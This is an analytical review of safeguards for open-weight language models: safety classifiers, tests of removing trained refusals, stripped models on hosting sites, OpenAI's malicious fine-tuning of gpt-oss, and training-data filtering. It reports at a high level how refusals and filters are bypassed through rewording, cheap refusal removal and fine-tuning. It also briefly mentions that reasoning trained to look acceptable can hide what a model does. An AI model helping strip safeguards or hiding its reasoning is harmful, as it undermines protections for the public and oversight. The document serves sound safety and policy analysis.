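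The 69% figure may be fairly accurate for single attempts. *Llama 4 Series Vulnerability Assessment*, by Protect AI, a security company that sells tools for testing AI systems, reports that Llama Guard 4 blocked 66.2% of attack prompts when paired with a Llama 4 model. But people can reword a blocked request and try again. If each wording had an independent 69% chance of being caught, the filter would stop all of three attempts only 33% of the time. Deployers can do much better if they suspend accounts that trigger several blocks. Llama Guard can also log requests, though deployers need someone to review the logs.

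The formula can overstate the filter's benefit because it counts harm that the model's own refusals might have prevented anyway. It can also understate the benefit because it leaves out ordinary users, who make no harmful attempts but may still get a dangerous answer about medicine or self-harm. Protecting these users is a large part of what Llama Guard is for.

### OpenAI's open classifiers

In October 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which it fine-tuned from its open-weight gpt-oss language models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifiers read a policy written by the deployer, reason about how it applies to a piece of text, and output a decision with the reasoning. Llama Guard can also read new categories, but Meta trained it on a particular list. OpenAI designed its classifiers for policies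 that were not in their training data, and gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating.

In OpenAI's hardest test, the classifier received several policies at once and had to answer correctly under all of them. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports scores of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one. Safety Reasoner, the tool OpenAI uses on its own services and did not publish, scored 52.2%.

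OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its reasoning models, which are also slow and expensive. On its own services, it often uses a small, fast classifier to select which content to examine more closely. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power. A deployer with thin margins may not want to pay for that much computing to run a safeguard nobody requires.

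Some researchers worried that publishing a classifier would help people defeat it. An attacker with a copy can test huge numbers of inputs in private, without risking an account ban. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s new safety tools*, quotes David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the Canadian institute Mila, as saying that the release would make it easier to get around these classifiers and similar safeguards. Attacks developed on open models also sometimes work on closed ones, so the release could also harm companies that don't install the published version.

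Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute replied that sharing a defence may cause some short-term pain but leads to stronger defences later. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued that determined attackers succeed anyway. His group had accidentally found a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. He thought it useful to give developers something that works on "the less-determined folks".

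Trager's reply is convincing for open-weight models, because a malicious user who runs the model doesn't need to study the classifier. The worry applies to deployed apps, where publishing the classifier could lower its catch rate. If that rate fell by half in the example above, the share of harm prevented would drop from about 6% to 3%. But many companies would have no filter if they had to build their own. Secrecy has also worked poorly in the past, as with the hidden list behind Stable Diffusion's filter.

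More recent tests suggest that the published classifiers perform poorly on the work people now give to AI. *SafePro* (2026) tested them on unsafe professional tasks for AI agents, which carry out work in many steps. gpt-oss-safeguard detected 50.5% of the unsafe tasks on average, from 30% in government work to 83% in the information sector. Qwen3Guard, a classifier from Alibaba, detected 10.9%. If the filter in the example had gpt-oss-safeguard's average detection rate instead of Llama Guard's 69%, it would prevent about 4% of the harm.

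GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose closed model, identified about nine in ten of the unsafe tasks when given definitions of the hazard categories. Deployers who can pay for a stronger model and are willing to send it their users' requests may therefore get much better protection than the free classifiers offer.

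## Trained refusals: what tests of their removal show

Trained refusals are part of the weights, so a user has to change the model itself to remove them, whereas they can remove Llama Guard by not running it. How much protection this gives depends on how hard the change is and how useful the altered model remains.

By the time a developer trains a model to refuse, its weights already encode much of the chemistry, virology and computer code in its training data. Refusal training changes whether the model answers but leaves most of this information in place. A refusal to answer a question about a toxin therefore doesn't show whether the weights contain the answer. If they do, the model can give it once the refusals are removed, which is why some developers try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data instead.

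### The Safety Gap Toolkit

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tested eleven models before and after removing their refusals. The models came from Meta's Llama 3 family (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family (0.5 billion to 72 billion).

To measure compliance, they asked each model 1,111 harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and a language model judged whether it had answered. To measure knowledge, they used WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related facts. These questions are harmless in themselves. The researchers took whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability, so a tendency to refuse couldn't lower the score. As a check on general ability, they had another model rate the answers to 100 trivia questions.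 They then combined the first two measures:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × compliance rate

safety gap = capability after removal − capability before removal

The original Llama 3 405B, for example, got 85% of the biology questions right but complied with only 3% of the harmful biology requests, for a product of about 0.03 (0.85 × 0.03). After its refusals were removed, it still got 85% right but complied with 80%, which raises the product to 0.68, an increase of 0.65.

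The table shows the biology results for the one removal method that the researchers managed to apply to all five sizes of Llama. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Parameters | Knowledge, before and after | Compliance, before and after | Trivia quality, before and after | Dangerous capability, before and after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57%, 57% | 2%, 58% | 80%, 58% | 0.01, 0.33 | 0.32 |
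| 3 billion | 66%, 67% | 3%, 70% | 89%, 74% | 0.02, 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73%, 73% | 0%, 73% | 93%, 70% | 0.00, 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 82%, 82% | 18%, 78% | 97%, 84% | 0.15, 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85%, 85% | 3%, 80% | 97%, 92% | 0.03, 0.68 | 0.65 |

Removing the refusals hardly changed the models' knowledge, so the refusals had only been hiding it. This method did make the models worse at trivia, especially the small ones. A second method raised compliance with the biology requests to 98% for the 8B model and 99% for the 70B model, while changing their trivia scores by only one point. The researchers couldn't produce a good 405B version with the second method. Trivia is also an easy test, and removing refusals may change a model in ways that it doesn't reveal. Still, someone can make a model compliant without making it much less capable.

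Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. This is broadly true, although the 70B model is an exception because it complied with 18% of the requests before any modification. The Qwen results show why the gap can mislead. The original 1.5B Qwen complied with 75% of the harmful biology requests and the original 72B with 21%. With the removal method used in the table, the gap grew from 0.03 to 0.60 between those sizes, but capability after removal rose only from 0.53 to 0.77. More than half of the gap's growth came from the larger original model refusing more. A model with no refusals would have a gap of zero and be no safer, so a threat model should start from the capability after removal.

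That capability score is a rough proxy, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. A model that complied with everything and guessed every answer would score 0.25. Correcting for guessing makes the score rise more steeply with model size, from about 0.25 for the smallest Llama to 0.64 for the largest, instead of from 0.33 to 0.68. A bigger problem is that picking the right option in a quiz is much easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure. The scores are good evidence that removing refusals exposes knowledge, but they don't measure how much that knowledge would help an attacker.

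Deployers can also damage refusals by accident. When the researchers fine-tuned the 8B Llama on examples with only safe replies, its compliance with harmful biology requests rose from 0% to 86%. A company that adapts a model to its own business may therefore give its customers a much more permissive product, and would have to test the refusals again to find out.

In 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers tested their models with safeguards removed. Meta's phishing test on versions of Llama 3 without safety training is a partial exception. A developer who tests only the original model learns how it will behave for ordinary users. In this data, the original 405B model looked about as safe as the 1B.

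### What removal cost in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic tried removing refusals from a much stronger model, GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 builds working cyberattacks almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models.

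*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) sets out Anthropic's figures on the removal of trained refusals from a Z.ai model. The removal took about 2,200 hours of processor time, or roughly $4,400, and Anthropic estimated that a practised team could do it for about $1,200. The model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before the removal and between 2% and 12% afterwards, with no drop in its performance on science questions. Z.ai had held the weights back for two weeks to finish its safety testing and harden the model, but altered copies were online within days of release.

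Vonk points out that Anthropic sells closed models and that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. The comparison with Claude also partly reflects a difference in access, because two of the three techniques were impossible through Anthropic's interface. But the cost of removing refusals doesn't depend on that comparison, and even $4,400 is trivial compared with the cost of training such a model.

Removing refusals from smaller models takes less effort. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes an investigation by the Financial Times, which worked with Alice, a company that sells AI security. The Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered Llama answered questions about a poison that the original wouldn't discuss, and an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code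 to steal credit card details. The developer of the removal software also claimed to have removed the refusals from the newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called the problem "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

None of this required much expertise. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the newspaper that removal might once have taken an informed and persistent person but was now much easier for the average person. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, similarly said in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that work that used to need a senior data scientist now needs an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400. Schwartz has a commercial interest in this claim, but the ten-minute test supports it, at least for models of that size.

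### One remover is enough

A refusal stops a person whose effort budget, meaning the money, time and skill they are willing to spend, is smaller than the cost of getting past it. Let b be the budget, c the cost of removing the refusals, and d the extra cost of finding and running a copy that somebody else has already stripped. As long as no such copy exists, the refusal stops everyone with b < c. Once one does, it stops only those with

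b < min(c, d)

For someone who was going to download the model anyway, d is a few minutes of searching. It then hardly matters whether c was $1,200 or $100,000, because only the first person had to pay it.

Someone will almost certainly remove the refusals from a popular model and publish the result. Suppose 100,000 people download the model, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of doing this. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100,000, or about 99.995%. The inputs are invented, but they would have to be far lower to change the conclusion. Making removal harder still helps if it delays the first published copy or makes removal too expensive for anyone willing to publish.

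Many models with their refusals removed are already available. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counted more than 6,500 there in July under three common labels, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, an academic study of altered models, draws on 8,608 repositories. Casper's search in late 2025 had already found about 7,000. These counts use different definitions, so they can't be combined to show a trend, and the number of models is weak evidence of how many people use them. The developer of the software in the Financial Times test claimed 13 million downloads for models made with it. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), Alice's own study, also puts downloads in the millions. One person may account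 for many downloads, and most downloads may have no harmful purpose.

A model's size can keep d high for a while. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, so a person with a laptop can't run it even if the stripped copy is free. But Gizmodo reported that a start-up in Palo Alto now rents out access to a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards. Customers can use it through a web browser, according to SC Media, a cybersecurity news site. The company presents the service as a tool for security testing. A service like this cuts the cost to a subscription, but it also brings back an operator who could keep logs and ban customers, so a careful criminal might prefer to rent the hardware and run a private copy.

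### What a hosting site can do

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals will do these things if asked, but its maker may have designed it for another purpose, or for no particular purpose. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on what the model was designed for, and the clearest evidence of that is often the uploader's description.

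In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a copy of GLM-5.3 that its maker had labelled as altered for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same maker still offered another stripped GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions. Other people's models that openly advertised cyberattack abilities also remained. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed one and left the rest. An uploader can often comply with a rule based on purpose by changing a model's description without changing its weights.

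Takedowns can still raise d. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this was quite different from offering stripped models to everyone without restriction. If Hugging Face removed all the stripped models, people would have to look on less familiar sites, where they might also worry about downloading malware. The developer of the removal software is already working to keep it available if the big sites take altered models down. Takedowns would therefore probably have little effect on people who know where to look, and more on curious beginners.

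### How much an intact refusal stops

The value of friction also depends on how well refusals work before anyone removes them. In July 2026, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism published the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. Testers graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorist activity. Almost a third of the replies gave meaningful help, which the testers defined as more than a person could put together from ordinary public sources.

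The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of replies, they warned about the danger but still supplied the content. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests on matters such as keeping an operation secret. They complied 17% of the time when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when the user made the same request but claimed to be doing research.

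The test sent each request as a single message with no second attempt, so a persistent user would probably get more harmful replies. However, the 27 models included two versions with their refusals removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests, so the share of harmful replies from intact models may be a few points lower than the overall figure. A reply that is rated more useful than a web search may still not help anyone carry out an attack.

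Some developers also train weaker refusals for some subjects than for others. British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a large Chinese open model, did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks, according to NIST, the US standards agency. A malicious user would therefore not need to remove its refusals before using it for that purpose.

### The case for friction

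Even so, 57% is a lot of refused requests, and most people who send a harmful request don't have a plan. They may be angry, curious or showing off, and may drop the matter if an app refuses, even if an expert could get around the refusal. Unlike an optional classifier, a trained refusal is part of every unaltered copy of the model.

A model that refuses a request also avoids encouraging the user. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told Michigan Public that some models with their refusals removed respond enthusiastically to talk of building a bomb, and he worried about the effect on someone with no other social contact. For such a person, the model going along with the idea may matter more than the technical content. This is a reason for deployers to keep refusals even where the information is easy to find.

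How much harm a removable refusal prevents depends on who would commit it. Suppose that, of 1,000 people who try to misuse a model, 900 will spend at most five minutes, 90 will spend an evening, and 10 will spend several thousand dollars. If removal costs $4,400 and no stripped copy exists, the refusal stops at least 990 of them. If anyone can find and run a stripped copy in half an hour, it still stops 900. As with an optional filter, this is a large benefit against harassment or petty fraud. The benefit is not large against a biological attack, where the ten matter most, because the refusal stops none of them once a stripped copy exists and perhaps none before.

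Trained refusals slow down unskilled users, but only until those users learn how to get past them. Michigan Public describes a cybercrime forum where one user asked how to get around a model's guardrails in order to make scam calls. That user had evidently run into a refusal and lacked the skill to get past it. Another user then recommended software for removing the guardrails. Refusals work longest against people who act alone and don't know whom to ask.

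There is little evidence on actual attacks. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But a model on a private computer leaves no logs with a provider, and investigators may take many months to learn which tools an attacker used. People have also used popular chatbots with their guardrails in place to plan mass violence, which suggests that some dangerous users choose the most convenient tool and never look for a model with its refusals removed.

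Refusals hinder people with good reasons to ask. Hugging Face turned to the open model GLM-5.2 to fight off an attacker after a commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Security researchers want models that will write attacks so they can test defences, and police may want one to simulate a terrorist plot. Stricter refusals would stop more casual misusers, but they would also lead more of these professionals to seek models with the refusals removed, and the copies made for them are available to everyone else.

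## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing the model a malicious user would make

A developer that expects someone to remove its model's refusals can remove them first and test the result. OpenAI did this before it released the open-weight language models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. It also trained the larger model to be as good as possible at dangerous tasks, to estimate what a well-funded attacker could make from it.

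*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) points out that Google and Meta had estimated the possible harm from Gemma and Llama 3 by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. Those figures describe only the model as published. Meta had also tested Llama 3 without guardrails, but had not fine-tuned it for hacking, as an attacker could.

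Few people would find the hardware an obstacle. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which anyone can rent, and the smaller one needs as little as 16 gigabytes.

### How the test worked

Malicious fine-tuning is further training that makes a model as capable as possible at a harmful task. Wallace and colleagues tried it on gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the other severe risk that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far below a worrying level and they doubted that a little more training would change that.

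OpenAI's researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to success at a task. They trained the biology version with a web browser, and the cybersecurity version in a coding environment on capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles where the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. They also trained the models to stop refusing requests, which brought the refusal rate close to zero without harming general ability. OpenAI kept the altered models private.

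The assumed attacker understands machine learning, can gather specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. This budget is at least 200 times what Anthropic spent on removing the refusals from a Z.ai model in 2026. It may approach the cost of the computing used to train gpt-oss-120b, which took OpenAI 2.1 million processor-hours, or $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. An attacker at the upper end of this budget would be limited more by know-how and data than by computing power.

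OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Under the framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The assumed attacker is a machine-learning expert with a million dollars, but a threshold based on novices still makes sense if that attacker shares the tuned model, because one capable group could then equip many novices. People already share models with their refusals removed.

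For comparison, Wallace and colleagues used o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below High. In biology, they tested a version without refusals, to approximate what an attacker could get by evading o3's safeguards. They also tested three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, without fine-tuning them.

### Results in biology

| Test | Expert score | Tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
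|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on creating a biological threat | 20% | Higher | Lower | About level with all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | Lower | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Clearly higher |

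The tuned model was strongest on written questions. The published gpt-oss scored zero on the long questions because it refused to answer, while the tuned version beat the experts. It remained worse than experts at diagnosing failed laboratory procedures, even after extra training aimed at that weakness. Its one-point lead over o3 means little, because Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, and o3 comes first on that test too in the model card, which uses the final version.

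SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average the tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio's wider assessment found it less reliable and less thorough than o3. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved some other biological material, but this had no visible effect on the scores.

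Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models. Their comparison probably exaggerates that gain, because they gave gpt-oss training and tools that the other open models mostly didn't get. The result also depended on timing. OpenAI started with DeepSeek R1-0528 as the main comparison, but Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and OpenAI relied on them to conclude that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do. If testing had finished a few weeks earlier, the same model would have looked like a bigger advance.

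### Results in cybersecurity

The tuning made hardly any difference in cybersecurity. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. On professional-level challenges, the tuned model scored three percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. OpenAI also built five simulated networks in which a model had to carry out an attack from start to finish. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0% on them.

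The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing its refusals did not improve its scores. Most of its failures were also general, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues think more practice on hacking puzzles added so little because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for long computer tasks.

Patience might have helped an attacker more than training. By their estimate, gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

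1 − (1 − p)^k

If the model can exploit a flaw once in 100 tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is 11% after 12 attempts and 97.5% after 367. An attacker studying a copy of a program on their own computer can fail hundreds of times and keep trying, but Wallace and colleagues point out that an attacker trying to stay hidden on another organisation's network usually can't. A threat model should therefore state how many attempts it allows and where the attacker makes them.

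### The case for release

OpenAI's reasoning can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. Malicious fine-tuning made gpt-oss about as dangerous as a realistic attacker could make it.
2. The test scores indicate how much the tuned model would help someone do serious harm.
3. The tuned model stayed below High, and a model below High is safe enough to publish.
4. Other open models could already do nearly as much.
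5. These findings will still hold after release.

Therefore, publishing gpt-oss adds little risk of severe harm.

An irreversible release depends on the assumption that the findings will last, which OpenAI's documents leave mostly implicit. The comparison with other open models gives OpenAI a partial fallback, because a release could add little risk even if the High threshold were in the wrong place. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on comparison alone, since a series of small advances could bring open models to the High threshold without any single release standing out.

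The argument covers only severe harm. In the model card, OpenAI separately reports more ordinary problems that deployers face. In one test, a user tried to make the model say a phrase the operator had forbidden. gpt-oss-120b obeyed the operator 78% of the time, compared with 92% for OpenAI's closed o4-mini. OpenAI also chose not to train the model's written reasoning to look acceptable, because such training can teach a model to hide what it is doing. The reasoning can therefore contain material that breaks OpenAI's policies, so OpenAI tells deployers not to show it to users unfiltered.

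### Was it the worst case?

The test was harsher than reality in one respect, because OpenAI used its best in-house training methods, which few attackers in 2025 could have matched. OpenAI also tried several other ways to improve the model's hacking, and none added more than four percentage points.

In other respects, OpenAI's testing may not have gone far enough. OpenAI acknowledges that its training data was limited and its tools were basic. It also did not try restoring the hazardous documents it had filtered out. In the model card, OpenAI says the capture-the-flag scores are probably lower bounds, because better tools could raise them substantially. No developer can test every modification, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists 16 unsolved technical challenges in making open models safe.

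OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to look for weaknesses in its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting and reported refusals separately from failures due to lack of ability. It declined to rerun every test with software that lets the model make several attempts and picks the best, because partial trials had suggested this would gain little.

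METR (2025) made 17 of those recommendations. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR's table lists eight. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study, but says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the model. The review therefore gives decent support to the study's method but much less to the decision to release the model.

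METR also describes a case outside the test's scope. A biology start-up with no harmful intent could retrain gpt-oss heavily for its own research and publish the result, and others could then build on it. OpenAI's seven-figure budget limits what one attacker spends, but not the total work that companies, universities and hobbyists put into a public model over several years.

A developer's own tests can also underestimate a model's capabilities. In August 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted that the company had underestimated its models' cyber skills, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. His admission is a reason to leave a margin for error, but it came a year after the gpt-oss study, so it doesn't show that the study was wrong.

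### Do the scores measure uplift?

OpenAI's study compared models with each other and with experts. It did not measure uplift directly, because nobody attempted a task with gpt-oss and then without it. Meta's hacking study with 62 employees made that kind of comparison, but it was too small to detect a moderate effect.

Most of the biology tests are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and they could overstate or understate the risk. A model that answers written questions well may be of little use to a novice who contaminates every sample, because much laboratory skill is manual and has never been written down. But a model that diagnoses failed experiments worse than an expert may still greatly help someone who doesn't know where to begin. OpenAI notes that gpt-oss can't look at images, which limits its use in a laboratory, though an attacker could get around some of that by describing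 what they see.

The cybersecurity results are easier to interpret. Wallace and colleagues argue that a very poor score shows that a model lacks skills it would need to attack on its own, though they don't treat a good score as proof of danger. A score of 0% on all five networks is strong evidence that the model lacks those skills. It is weaker evidence about how much the model would help a skilled criminal who uses it for parts of the job, such as writing code or searching for flaws.

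The scores are good evidence that gpt-oss was not much more dangerous than other open models of August 2025, but weaker evidence that models at that level gave novices no meaningful help.

### Where "High" begins

The biology judgement depended heavily on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in published laboratory procedures. It was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline before the gpt-oss study. METR therefore wanted extra checks on it. An earlier version turned out to overestimate performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. One recommendation was to leave ProtocolQA out of the threshold because it represents real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it, replying that removing it would leave a major gap. Every model also scored below the expert baseline on the new test with unpublished procedures,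 which supports that decision.

METR also asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement based on scores, threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI mentioned "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a model counts as outperforming experts. On the multiple-choice questions about practical know-how, every model scored above 63%, a score that about one in five individual experts exceeded. None scored above 80%, which is what a panel of experts gets when its most common answer to each question is taken as the panel's answer. An outsider can't tell which of these baselines OpenAI used, or how close the tuned model came to the threshold.

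OpenAI reasonably argues that no single number can show whether a model is dangerous. But a company could set its thresholds in advance and still use judgement afterwards. METR suggests showing concrete thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before testing begins, which would at least make it harder for the company to change them after seeing the scores.

OpenAI also used the same High threshold that it applies to closed models. It can't add safeguards to weights after publishing them, so a release like gpt-oss needs a larger margin below that threshold. The month before gpt-oss was released, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology, so its best closed models were already reaching that level.

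### How the test ages

Let a be the tuned model's ability on the day of the test, g(t) the improvement that attackers can add by a later time t, and T the level at which the developer would refuse to publish. The decision to release remains sound on its own terms only while:

a + g(t) < T

OpenAI measured *a* but did not forecast *g(t)* or publish *T*, so nobody outside the company can work out how long the clearance should last.

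g(t) grows as attackers get better software for directing models, better training methods, and stronger models from which to generate training data. It also grows as repeated attempts get cheaper. In its 2026 tests of newer models, AISI estimated that a simulated attack with 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and output cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. At that price, 367 such runs would cost about $440. In 2025 Wallace and colleagues thought that many attempts might be feasible for well-resourced attackers, but by 2026 an ordinary person could have paid for them.

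This ageing now matters less for gpt-oss than it might have. Once a better open model exists, a sensible attacker will use it instead of spending a million dollars to improve an old one. The risk then depends on whether the better model's developer tested it as thoroughly as OpenAI tested gpt-oss.

### The open models of 2026

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, ran a related test before it released its Inkling models in 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* credits OpenAI with the framework and describes versions of Inkling that the company fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Those versions gave no new uplift on the company's tests of weapons-related knowledge and cyberattacks. Thinking Machines describes training the models to stop refusing, but not training them to become better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI also did.

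Z.ai checked GLM-5.3 differently. It delayed releasing the weights, specifically citing the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model during the two-week delay and that Z.ai published its scores on two hacking benchmarks. These scores are useful to defenders, but they describe the model as Z.ai made it, and an attacker with a large budget could train it further.

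Government tests don't fill this gap. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models it tested in 2026, and therefore thinks its results are slightly low. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, measured how well GLM-5.2's safeguards resisted requests written to get past them, but noted that people who run the model themselves can get around the safeguards. So some of the strongest open models have had less demanding public tests than gpt-oss.

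They are also much more capable. According to NIST, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 in overall ability and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February 2026 in cyber skills. In AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI's network differs from the five OpenAI used, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a year earlier no model had completed any of OpenAI's five without help.

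*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment in July 2026, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. One of the benchmarks in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete working attack.

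Frontier models no longer have the weakness in biology that did most to keep gpt-oss below High. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, and that open models are generally four to eight months behind closed ones. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent as High, and the open model GLM-5.2 is similar in overall ability to a closed model released five months after it. General ability is only a rough guide to ability in biology, but it seems likely that the best open models have passed the level at which OpenAI considered gpt-oss safe to publish.

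In August 2025, OpenAI judged all the models it had evaluated to be meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. In September 2026, it placed its closed model Astra at "Critical", the level above High. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, given suitable tools and access, discover new vulnerabilities in many strongly defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, one with similar skills would appear between about January and April 2027. AISI cautions that the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps in cyber ability.

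## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A worst-case test like OpenAI's shows a developer how dangerous a model could become, but doesn't make it safer. If the result is worrying, the developer can instead train a model that never learns the dangerous material. Like a trained refusal, this safeguard is part of the weights, but an attacker needs different things to defeat it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes refusal training as a "wrapper" over abilities the model still has, so the attacker only has to unlock them. If the model never learned the material, the attacker must teach it to the model, which takes suitable documents as well as computing power.

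*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest test of this idea. The researchers, mainly from AISI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, trained several language models from scratch. The models were identical except that almost all text on certain areas of biology had been filtered out of the training data for some of them. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material.

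### How the filter worked

The main training set contained about 410 million web documents, too many for people to read. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove published science that is harmless in itself but close to what someone making a biological weapon would need. Experts had already collected about 15,000 research papers of this kind. The researchers used a Llama model to pick out technical terms in these papers that rarely appear in ordinary writing, which gave them a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

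A simple program then searched every document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training set. The rest went to a small classifier, which the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. They set it to discard a document if it gave any part more than about a 1% chance of being relevant.

In a test on labelled documents, the blocklist flagged 98% of the relevant ones, but about half of what it flagged was irrelevant. The terms included "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", so plenty of ordinary medical writing contained two of them. The classifier was meant to keep such documents in the training data.

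The stronger of the two main filters removed every document the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. It removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a short final stage that used more scientific text. The weaker filter was the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 5.0% of documents.

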